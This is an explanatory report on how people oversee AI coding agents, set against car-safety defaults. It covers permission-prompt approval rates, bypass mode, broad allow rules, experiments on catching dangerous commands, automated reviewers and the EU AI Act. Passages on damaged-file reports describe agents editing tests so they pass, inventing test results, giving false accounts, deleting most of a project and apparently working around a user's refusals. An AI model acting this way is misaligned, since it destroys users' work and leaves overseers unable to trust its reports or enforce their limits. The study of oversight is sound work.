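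Australia's rating programme, ANCAP, has moved faster. CarExpert's *2026 ANCAP safety protocols are here* reports that ANCAP now penalises intrusive or badly calibrated systems and assesses the sensitivity of collision warnings, emergency braking and lane support. It also tests whether these systems work as well at night and in rain as in daylight. *New ANCAP Rules Target Nagging Beeps, Buttons and Door Handles* (Zurvas, 2026) reports that cars can earn points for driver monitoring that doesn't beep at people who are already watching the road.

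These changes partly correct a problem that the ratings helped to create. Euro NCAP's secretary general, Michiel van Ratingen, complained in a 2023 interview quoted by Passingham that carmakers had installed poor systems "just to get the points". But the programme gave points for having a feature on by default and none for making it pleasant to use, so it was predictable that some carmakers would do no more than the ratings required. The new tests also give carmakers a reason to make the features pleasant to use.

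### The car that wouldn't start without a seat belt

American regulators once went much further than a default. For the 1974 model year, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration required most new cars to have a seat-belt interlock. If a sensor detected weight in an outer front seat, the engine wouldn't start until the person there fastened the belt. A heavy bag of groceries or a dog on the passenger seat could also keep the engine from starting.

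The interlock did get more people to wear belts. *Safety belt use in automobiles with starter-interlock and buzzer-light reminder systems* (Leon Robertson, 1975) reported that about 59% of drivers in cars with interlocks wore them, compared with about 28% in 1973 models that had only a buzzer and a light. Still, about four in ten drivers were unbelted in cars designed not to start unless the driver's belt was fastened. Some had disconnected the system, and others could unfasten the belt after starting the engine.

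Many owners hated the interlock, and some complained to their representatives. In October 1974, Congress responded by barring the agency from requiring interlocks. The same law also barred a milder measure, requiring belt reminders that sounded for more than eight seconds, and Congress didn't lift that limit until 2012. Americans did later accept laws that fined people for not wearing a belt, starting with New York's in 1984, so they didn't oppose every form of compulsion.

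The interlock roughly doubled belt use, but drivers couldn't switch it off, so they got Congress to end the requirement. A similar backlash is less likely in Europe, where cars have an off switch. Brake's respondents seem to want this compromise of mandatory systems that drivers can switch off. About two-thirds thought speed assistance should be mandatory on new cars, but 56% wanted drivers to choose which features to use, and 44% favoured having no way to turn them off.

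### When a default is enough

A default is most useful for a feature that people would accept but might never get around to turning on. Emergency braking is close to this kind of feature, since it rarely intervenes in normal driving. Turning such a feature back on every time the car starts barely inconveniences drivers, and it protects those who forgot they had switched it off.

When drivers can't stand a feature, a stronger default changes how they avoid it. Some will switch it off on every trip, some will leave it on but ignore it, and some will avoid buying the car. Eileen, a 75-year-old driver whose Hyundai misread speed limits and swerved around parked cars, told Which? that she had considered getting an old car without the technology. The budget brand Dacia told Passingham that it accepts lower safety ratings partly because its customers don't want to use or pay for some of these features.

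Drivers are likely to keep more of a system if they can turn off only the part that bothers them. The EU requires carmakers to let drivers easily silence the warning sounds for emergency braking and emergency lane keeping without disabling anything else. For speed assistance, carmakers may offer a silent visual warning but don't have to.

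## What do users do with an AI agent's permission prompts?

Users approve nearly all the permission prompts they see, and many save allow rules or use bypass mode to see fewer. Some users watch the agent as it works or check what it has produced, so neither habit proves that a user has stopped supervising it.

### What changes as users gain experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides the earliest large set of figures. It was published when Claude Code still asked for approval by default. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full auto-approval, approving nothing by hand, in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% among people who had used it for about 750 sessions.

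Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the agent's work from a user's message until it stops. Anthropic concludes that people change how they supervise as they gain experience, with new users checking each action in advance and rarely needing to step in later, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong.

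This is plausible, but the extra interruptions may be the same objections that new users make by answering no to a prompt, since someone who has turned prompts off can only interrupt. The interruption rate also covers all interactive sessions, so it doesn't show whether the people who turned prompts off are the ones who interrupt. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

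Users seem to interrupt agents mostly to get the work right. Anthropic used its Claude model to sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of cases the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had enough help to continue alone (7%), wanted to do the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). Stopping a dangerous action isn't among these common reasons, though some of the corrections may have done so.

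Users also let an agent take many actions between interruptions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that each user message set off about 10 actions on average. At that rate, someone who interrupts 9% of turns does so about once every 110 actions. Either a user who follows the work closely or one who glances at the screen now and then might interrupt that often.

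The most experienced users used the agent unusually often. The February figures cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Users who disliked giving the agent so much freedom may have used it less or quit before reaching that point. Some of the rise in auto-approval could therefore be due to which users stayed, rather than to users changing their habits.

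### Broad rules and bypass mode

In spring 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts and that many had saved blanket allow rules for convenience.

OpenAI found similar habits among staff using Codex, its coding agent, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. By default, Codex runs commands in a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections they can reach. It asks the user before doing anything outside the sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, 720 would have produced a prompt.

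Users dealt with these prompts in three ways that worried the team. Some switched to Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox's limits. Some saved rules that let too many commands run outside the sandbox. Others approved commands without fully understanding the consequences, because they lacked expertise, were tired of reviewing, or both.

Trębacz and colleagues report that a "sizable minority" of users in OpenAI's internal traffic allowed every command that began with the word `python`, but they don't say how large the minority was. Such a command can run any Python program, so the rule permits almost anything the user could do. One settings file allowed Codex to start another copy of itself in YOLO mode without asking the user. These users worked at a company that builds AI agents, so ignorance of the risks probably isn't the main explanation.

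Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, and that the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. It says 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python, which it considers nearly equivalent to allowing any command. The natural reading is that these are percentages of all active users, in which case almost everyone who had written a rule had written a very broad one. If they are percentages of only the users who had written rules, about half had.

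Writing a rule into a settings file takes more thought than clicking yes, so these users had decided they wanted fewer prompts. They may not have meant to allow everything the rule covered, though. A programmer who is tired of approving test scripts could easily write a rule that allows Python and think of it as a rule for test scripts.

Some 62% of users had also removed prompts at some point by using bypass mode or clicking "don't ask again" for a shell command. That figure is a poor measure of risk because it groups people who turned off prompts for one harmless command with people who turned off all prompts. The 25% of interactive sessions that started in bypass mode are a clearer sign. Some of those sessions may have run in isolated environments, where Anthropic considers bypass mode acceptable, but it doesn't report how many.

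### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

By August, the approval rate Anthropic reported had risen from 93% to 97%, so the refusal rate had fallen by more than half. Users may have become less attentive, newer models may have proposed fewer bad actions, and users who disliked the prompts may have moved to auto mode, which Anthropic had introduced in the meantime. Anthropic gives no details of how it calculated either figure, so the two may not be comparable.

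Even a reliable approval rate wouldn't show how well people review. Suppose that 1% of prompts deserve refusal. Four very different reviewers, each answering 10,000 prompts, would produce these results:

| Reviewer | Dangerous actions refused | Safe actions refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 100 of 100 | 0 | 99% |
| Approves everything | 0 of 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Refuses every dangerous action and some unwanted safe ones | 100 of 100 | 200 | 97% |
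| Refuses 3% of prompts at random | 3 of 100 | 297 | 97% |

Two of these reviewers have the same approval rate, although one catches every dangerous action and the other catches almost none. The approval rate is 1 − *dc* − (1 − *d*)*r*, where *d* is the share of prompts that should be refused, *c* is the catch rate and *r* is the share of safe actions refused. The catch rate therefore can't be worked out from the approval rate alone.

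The refusal rate limits how many dangerous actions users can catch. People who refuse 3% of prompts can catch every dangerous action only if no more than 3% of prompts are dangerous. If 6% were, they would catch half at best. Anthropic doesn't report what share of Claude Code's prompts are dangerous. In OpenAI's sample, an automated reviewer refused 7 of the 720 requests, or about 1%, and OpenAI treats the high approval rate as a sign that the reviewer rarely gets in the way. If Claude Code's prompts are similar, its users refuse about three times as many as safety requires.

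Anthropic has a better argument that users approve single requests without paying attention. Claude Code can present a plan for approval before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of single requests. So users don't approve everything, but a plan gives them more to disagree with. A plan can be safe and still not be what the user wanted, and rejecting it is a normal way to get a better one. Once users have approved a plan, they have less reason to reject the commands that carry it out.

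The gap also fits how people divide the work with the agent. Anthropic estimates that users in the 400,000 sessions made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it, such as which commands to run. Someone who leaves those choices to the agent will seldom refuse a command, even after reading it.

Researchers can measure attention only with prompts that they already know to be dangerous, as Anthropic did in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers.

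### Growing trust or fading attention?

Anthropic has interpreted its data in two ways. In February it wrote that experienced users weren't necessarily giving up oversight, and argued against rules that would require a person to approve every action. In August it wrote that many users were probably "clicking through reflexively", and argued for replacing prompts with auto mode. Both interpretations could be right, because the first was about people who had turned prompts off and the second was about people still answering them. But each also supported what the company wanted at the time.

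Some evidence supports growing trust. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People can reasonably supervise an agent less when it makes fewer mistakes.

Anthropic also studied agents that its customers had built on its models, and found some form of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. The drop isn't surprising, because long tasks are harder to approve step by step, but it leaves less supervision where mistakes may be harder to spot. The true figures are probably lower, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

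Users' own accounts support both interpretations. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 practitioners answered questions about permission requests and could choose several answers. They reported the following habits:

| Habit | Share |
|---|---|
| Checks requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Checks unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |
| Skims requests | 33.6% |
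| Mainly checks which file the request names | 31.8% |
| Refuses blanket permission and prefers to be asked each time | 22.4% |
| Approves by default | 20.6% |

Most respondents therefore say they save their attention for requests that look risky. That is a sensible way to handle dozens of prompts, but it fails when a risky request looks routine, as `python3 setup.py` can.

The interviews suggest that people also pay less attention for reasons other than trust. One participant had been concerned about permissions at first, but after many similar requests "stopped caring". Another said that if they had three hours to deliver something, they would read nothing, test the result and ship it. In the survey, 42.1% said they sometimes skip the agent's reasoning or read only part of it because of limited time, fatigue or too much information. By comparison, 31.8% said they supervise less closely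 once an agent has proved reliable.

Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. A tool that learned from the approvals of a user working to a deadline would keep approving the same kinds of action afterwards, when the user might want to check them.

Users can't always be sure that a refusal has worked, either. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex while debugging. Eventually the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee believed it had found a way around the refusals. Agents are supposed to try another approach when a user blocks one, but this user couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits they had set. After an experience like this, people may see less reason to read the next prompt.

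The data give fairly good evidence that users intervene selectively to improve the agent's work, but much weaker evidence that they intervene when an action is dangerous. These are different skills, because a user can usually see when the agent has misunderstood the task but may not know what a command will do.

### Reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files, from February 2024 to March 2026. The reports cover 13 coding tools, and most come from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. In 105 of them, the user's review of the agent's actions was part of the problem. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information. Some reports fell into both groups.

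Users were rarely the only cause of the reported problems. The model's errors contributed to 168 reports, and the program around the model to 218. Checking prompts more carefully would not have helped when, for example, the program's filters wrongly classified a command as safe and the agent ran it.

One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. The user had a good reason to turn the protection off for that one job, but it stayed off afterwards, just as a car's lane warning can stay off after a driver disables it on one annoying trip.

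Users also sometimes remove a protection because of the prompts it creates. A sandbox can block legitimate work, such as building a program or running its tests, and the tool then offers to rerun the command outside the sandbox. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, users who keep getting these offers may disable the sandbox altogether.

A prompt can also make a broad permission look like a small convenience. In one example, Codex was asked to replace a single word in a file and showed the user a long chain of shell commands. One option was to approve the chain and stop further prompts for `sed -i`, which edits files directly. To judge that option, the user would have had to work out both what the commands did and how much it would allow Codex to do later without asking.

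These reports show how things go wrong but not how often, because people write about an agent that wiped their drive and not about an uneventful afternoon in bypass mode. Also, 83 of the 290 reports describe a flaw that nobody had shown to cause harm.

### Checking the finished work

Many users would rather judge the result than each step. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 52.3% said they check the result after the agent finishes. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), 17 experienced developers talked more about reviewing finished work than about any other form of oversight, and rarely watched the agent work. Most of the developers gave their agents small tasks, which are easier to check afterwards, and twelve worked at the same company as the researchers.

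How closely the developers checked the agent's work depended on the project. One read and approved every line of code that other people's work would rely on, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype.

Dhanorkar and colleagues identify four shortcuts that developers used to save time:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
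- They skimmed the code and the agent's summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

The reports of damaged files show how these shortcuts can fail. Some agents changed the tests to make them pass instead of fixing the code, and others made up test results. Among incidents where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as though nothing had gone wrong in 68% and gave a false account in 11%. In such cases, a developer who relied on the tests or the agent's summary could have missed the problem.

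Users usually noticed the damage, but often could not fully undo it. In the reports that showed whether and when users noticed, 83% noticed immediately and 10% later. The true share who notice is probably lower, since people can't report harm they never discover. In 40% of the cases where the outcome was known, the user could not fully recover what was lost.

On shared projects, a second person may check the agent's work. Programmers submit a change as a pull request, which someone else normally reviews before merging it into the main code. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) looked at public projects on GitHub and found that in mid-2025, over half of merged agent-written pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for pull requests written by people.

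That is encouraging, but the reviewer was often the person who had used the agent. In 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, only that developer had examined the change, while the comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. This developer didn't write the code, so they can review it with some distance, but they asked for it and probably want it merged. Agarwal and colleagues found that agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if this developer counts as independent, and less if they don't.

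They also contrast their results with research by Yu and colleagues, in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. The two findings are compatible because more agent-written changes can get a reviewer while each reviewer looks less closely.

Studies of reviewers' comments also conflict. Agarwal and colleagues found less discussion of agent-written pull requests than of human-written ones. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of the five agents it examined drew more comments, even though projects merged the work of all five faster. Comments from automated tools may explain some of the disagreement, because they can make a review look busier than it was.

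Reviewers often leave no visible trace. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) found review comments on only 1,501 of 6,819 accepted agent-written pull requests, or 22%. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found that reviewers had asked for changes or added their own code in 15.4% of merged agent-written pull requests. A reviewer who merges a change without commenting may have read it and found nothing wrong, or may not have read it. Neither these figures nor the approval rate for prompts shows which happened.

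### Mostly programmers, and mostly vendors' data

Only the companies that make the agents can see how millions of users answer real prompts. OpenAI, like Anthropic, published its figures while promoting an automated reviewer. Outside researchers have had to rely on what users say and on public complaints and code. Salerno and colleagues recruited participants through professional contacts and social media, which may have attracted people with strong opinions about permissions.

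Nearly all of this evidence also concerns programming, where oversight is easier than in most work. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, compare it with the previous version and often undo a change. Anthropic notes that people may be slower to move from approving each action to general monitoring in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

The mix of users is also changing. Anthropic could infer the user's occupation in about 70% of the 400,000 sessions. Software and data workers were the largest group, but among occupations outside software, management, sales and legal were growing fastest. One of Anthropic's examples is a lawyer who builds a script to find missing clauses in a folder of contracts. In manual mode, Claude Code would ask that lawyer to approve shell commands they may not understand.

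## Do people catch a dangerous action when an agent asks about it?

People usually approve a dangerous action when the request comes among many harmless ones. In an experiment by Anthropic, about six in seven did. People are much better at catching dangerous actions when they expect them, but they are bad at judging whether they have checked enough.

### One false prompt per tester

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study published in August 2026. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about how they answered permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving the command did no damage because only the displayed text was false.

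Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Auto mode's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Habituation would produce that fall, but testers approved most dangerous commands even early on, so habituation during the session explains only part of the failure. Some testers may have brought the habit from other software.

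By the end of a long session, testers refused 5% of dangerous requests, which may be little better than refusing at random. Claude Code's users refuse 3% of single requests, most of which are probably harmless, and the testers may have refused harmless requests at a similar rate. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless requests the testers refused.

The overall rate of 13.6% is much closer to the early rate than to the late one, so most testers probably saw the false prompt fairly early. A programmer who answers hundreds of prompts a day may be more like the testers who saw it late.

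### What the testers added to the reviewer

Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused six that auto mode allowed. The other two outcomes follow by subtraction:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a refusal from either one had been enough to stop a command, together they would have stopped 943. Adding the person would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

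That gain is small partly because the testers missed so many commands, and partly because they tended to miss the same ones as the reviewer. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, rather than six. Those 116 commands may have looked less alarming to people too.

Far fewer commands would be stopped if the person could overrule the reviewer. Testers approved 800 of the 937 commands the reviewer had blocked. If their approval had been final, only 137 of the 1,053 commands (13%) would have been stopped. This is a worst case, because someone who has just learned that a reviewer blocked a command would probably check it more carefully than the testers did.

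Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a business runs on. The experiment doesn't contradict this advice, because reading three commands before changing a live database is different from answering a sixtieth prompt in a test. But it also doesn't show that someone reviewing those three commands would catch a dangerous action.

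### How far off could the 13.6% be?

The testers didn't own the code and had little to lose if a command destroyed it. Most people would probably guard their own work more carefully, so the figure may be too low for ordinary users. Like some of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed, the testers may also have relaxed because the agent could do little harm.

The testers' skills are also uncertain. Anthropic's article calls them "paid professional testers", while a chart caption quoted by the software developer Willison (2026) calls them "paid developers". If some rarely used shell commands, experienced programmers would have caught more dangerous actions.

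Other features of the experiment probably made the danger easier to catch. People who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care, although these testers may have thought that only their coding counted. The commands were also clearly dangerous and may have had nothing to do with the task. In real work, a harmful command often looks like a sensible next step, such as a clean-up that also deletes a folder someone still needs.

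Anthropic sells the automated reviewer, but the vendor recorded the testers' answers, so there was little room for bias in the count. There was more room for bias in the choice of commands, since commands that suited the reviewer would have widened the gap. Anthropic also gives no figure for how many harmless commands the reviewer would have blocked in these sessions, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

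The fall from 17% to 5% is less certain than the overall rate, because Anthropic doesn't say whether it assigned the position of the false prompt at random. Only testers with long sessions could reach 50 prompts. The fall overstates the effect of repetition if they got there by clicking quickly, since they were probably less careful from the start, and understates it if they got there by working thoroughly.

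These points would shift the result in different directions, and nobody has measured by how much. But even if people guarding their own code refused three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve about 59% of them.

In May and June 2026, Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among the flagged sessions that used manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the level of deleting rows from a live database. The figure for auto mode was 2.4%. Serious harm therefore gets past some people even when they are working on their own projects. The 6.3% covers only flagged sessions, so it isn't a rate for ordinary ones. Users also chose their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

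### Did they not look, or not understand?

A tester who approves a dangerous command may not have read it, or may have read it and missed the danger. A browser game gives some idea of how well people spot danger when they are looking for it. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed about 409,000 decisions by players who approved or denied an agent's commands against the clock. The game warned players about threats, and about 34% of the commands were dangerous.

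The average player caught about two-thirds of the threats. Players missed 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes every file on the computer. This suggests many of Anthropic's testers could have recognised a clearly dangerous command if they had been looking for one. The comparison is loose, because the players had no other work to do and many probably came from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers.

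Some players also scored well by refusing too much. About 35% caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. Players blocked `rm -rf dist/` 45% of the time, although it only deletes files that the next build will recreate.

The threat players missed most often was `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% approved. The command runs a script stored in the project. As with `python3 setup.py`, the danger was in the script, which in the game sent data to an outside address. The agent's log, just above the prompt, showed the script's contents. Players missed the three threats hidden behind familiar script names like this one 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to send data out or run hostile code. They seem to have judged commands largely by appearance, so they trusted `npm run` more than `rm -rf`.

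People seem much more likely to refuse a dangerous action when they expect one. In Hossain and colleagues' study, half of the volunteers' decisions involved a violation, and they refused 45% to 76% of the violations, depending on the prompt. Anthropic's testers faced only one dangerous command per session and refused 14% of those commands. The tasks differed too much to attribute the whole gap to expectations. But dangerous actions are rare in everyday work with an agent, so experiments with many of them probably overestimate how well people supervise agents.

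### Checking the work and still missing the fault

People have more time when they judge an agent's finished work than when they answer a prompt. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they judge it. The researchers asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with an agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it had a visible fault, which made an automatic check fail and came with a comment pointing out the problem. In the other two it had a silent fault, which the check didn't detect. Participants had to pass the check before handing in their work, but the instructions warned that it covered only basic functions.

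Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults with a usable result (39%). In 65 of the 71 cases they went beyond the required check, but often in the wrong way, such as by running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code.

In one task, the agent wrote a function to add up a member's charges, but the function ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing with cancelled charges would not necessarily reveal the error. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see a nonzero balance when it should have been zero.

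Participants failed to fix 43 faults. They missed 34 of them because they didn't run a test or read the code in a way that would have exposed the fault. In five cases, participants had the evidence on screen but didn't realise what it meant. In the other four, they recognised the fault but failed to correct it.

People who knew Python better fixed more of the silent faults. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Using agents often may therefore do little to help people catch faults if they don't know the subject well enough to check the work.

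A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the effect needs a larger study. If the effect holds up, noticing one mistake will do little to help users catch another an hour later.

The 39% depends heavily on which faults the researchers planted, since success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The agent's first attempt was also wrong in four of the six tasks, which should have made participants more suspicious than they would be of a good agent. But one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth much effort, a weakness this study shares with Anthropic's.

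### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Agents that browse the web encounter designs meant to steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box agreeing to share their data. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 22 people 16 tasks each on mock websites, with one manipulative design per site. Participants did eight tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, on the other eight. They supervised by watching a recording of Operator at work, with the option to pause it, let it continue or skip the task.

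Tang and colleagues report that supervising an agent made people less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their figures show an improvement in only ten. In four others, everyone avoided the manipulation both alone and when supervising, and in the remaining two, people did slightly worse when supervising. Only 10 to 12 people did each task in each condition, so one person's choice could change a result by eight to ten percentage points.

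The improvement doesn't all belong to the human supervisors. When Operator worked alone, it avoided the trap in 11 of the tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other five. Those five are the closest to a permission prompt:

| Manipulation | Avoided it alone | Avoided it when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful option selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded checkbox | 45% | 82% |
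| Forced disclosure of personal data | 25% | 50% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Relevant information disguised | 20% | 33% |

Supervisors resisted four of the five manipulations better than people working alone did, but they still fell for three of the five at least half the time. Many accepted the forced registration because they thought it was normal for a website to require an account. Asking for approval doesn't help much when the harmful step looks normal.

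People often escaped a trap without noticing it, by stopping the agent when it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. This precaution was sensible and it worked, but the purchase was fictional, so they lost nothing by abandoning it. Someone who needed the item might have let the agent carry on.

Watching the agent also narrowed what people looked at. Several participants looked only at the product Operator had picked, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Thirteen of the 22 participants had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Participants reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of the tasks they supervised and 59% of those they did alone. The study is small enough that this difference could be due to chance, so the participants' descriptions are better evidence of narrowed attention.

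### Do people know when their attention has lapsed?

People who have stopped reading prompts can take a break or give the agent less freedom, but they will carry on as before if they don't realise they have stopped.

People's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have missed a fault. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants who missed a silent fault still rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. They were almost as confident when they had missed a fault as when they had fixed one.

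They were somewhat better at judging their own effort. Sixteen people caught one silent fault and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a point higher on the task where they caught the fault. But they may have thought they had been thorough because they found a fault. Time was a clearer sign, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where people dealt with the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. The extra time doesn't necessarily mean they checked more carefully, though, since repairing a fault also takes time.

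People sometimes knowingly accept an AI's work without checking it. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users. One knew they did this and called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Another said that when very busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." A third had noticed they were doing it only after the AI cited an article that didn't exist.

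Many of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues also reported their own lapses, which suggests that they were aware of them. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved some kinds of action without close review, compared with 67% of less careful code reviewers. That difference could be due to chance, so reviewing code carefully apparently does not make people more careful with approval prompts.

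Developers who knew about the risks didn't report approving actions more carefully either. Among those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such problem. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents, so it probably isn't just that heavy users hear about more incidents and also approve more actions. Awareness may instead make people more honest about their habits. Either way, warning users about the dangers is unlikely to be enough to make them read their prompts.

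Other lapses are harder to notice in oneself. In the psychology experiment *Dissociation of Subjectively Reported and Behaviorally Indexed Mind Wandering*, researchers interrupted people during a long, dull monitoring task to ask where their attention was. It had wandered about a third of the time, and in 66% of those cases people said they had been unaware of where it was. Programmers using an agent have more to occupy them than those volunteers did, but they too may not realize they have stopped reading until someone asks.

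People can also follow an agent's judgement without realising how much they rely on it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts worked with Claude Code on a realistic statistical problem. At four points, the analysts had to choose between two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin report in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* that the analysts matched the agent's choice 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had ignored it.

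Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Both choices were reasonable, so nobody missed a danger, and the agent may simply have persuaded them. Even so, a manager would have learned little about the agent's influence by asking these analysts whether they had made up their own minds.

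Users' approval is also a poor guide to whether an agent's help is sound. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research on real conversations with Claude that users rated favourably even though their beliefs, values or actions had become less aligned with reality.

Outside feedback may help when people misjudge how well they check. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results on the first three tasks before they started the next three, and the share of silent faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They checked about as often as before but chose better tests. Their confidence stayed almost as high, so the feedback seems to have improved their checking more than their judgement of it. Practice or suspicion could explain some of the gain, since one participant began to think the tasks contained traps.

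Evidence from simpler monitoring tasks is mixed on whether feedback helps people stay attentive. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, regular feedback reduced the usual decline in attention in two experiments but had no effect in a third. People who approve an agent's commands seldom get such feedback. They learn that a command was harmful only when they notice the damage, and if they approve a harmless one without reading it, they get no sign that they weren't paying attention.

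## What do laws and deployment plans assume about the human overseer?

Laws and deployment plans usually make sure someone can refuse or stop what an AI system does. They do much less to make sure this person is paying attention and has time to think. Guidance for AI agents now often mentions approval fatigue, where people approve prompts with less and less attention because there are so many, but it still leaves much of the remedy to users.

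### Five conditions for a working check

"A human in the loop" usually means that a person reviews what an automated system does and can step in. That person can prevent a harmful action only if five conditions hold:

1. The check is switched on, and software enforces it.
2. The person notices the request.
3. The person understands what the action will do.
4. The person has the time and authority to refuse.
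5. A refusal comes early enough to stop the harm.

The check fails if any one of the five conditions is missing. Bypass mode removes the check, and even a careful reader can misjudge a prompt for `python3 setup.py` without knowing what the file contains. If each condition held 90% of the time when those above it in the list did, the check would work only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

Paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved about six in seven of the dangerous commands, even though the prompt always appeared, they were free to refuse, and the command couldn't run until they answered. A rule that requires a prompt, a pause and a "no" button therefore offers little protection if people don't read or understand the request.

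### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. The requirement would probably cover an agent that ranks job applicants, but usually not a coding agent that repairs a failing test.

The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

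- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar
- "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on it, which the Act calls automation bias.

The European Commission's *Article 26* text requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it if they have reason to think it poses a risk.

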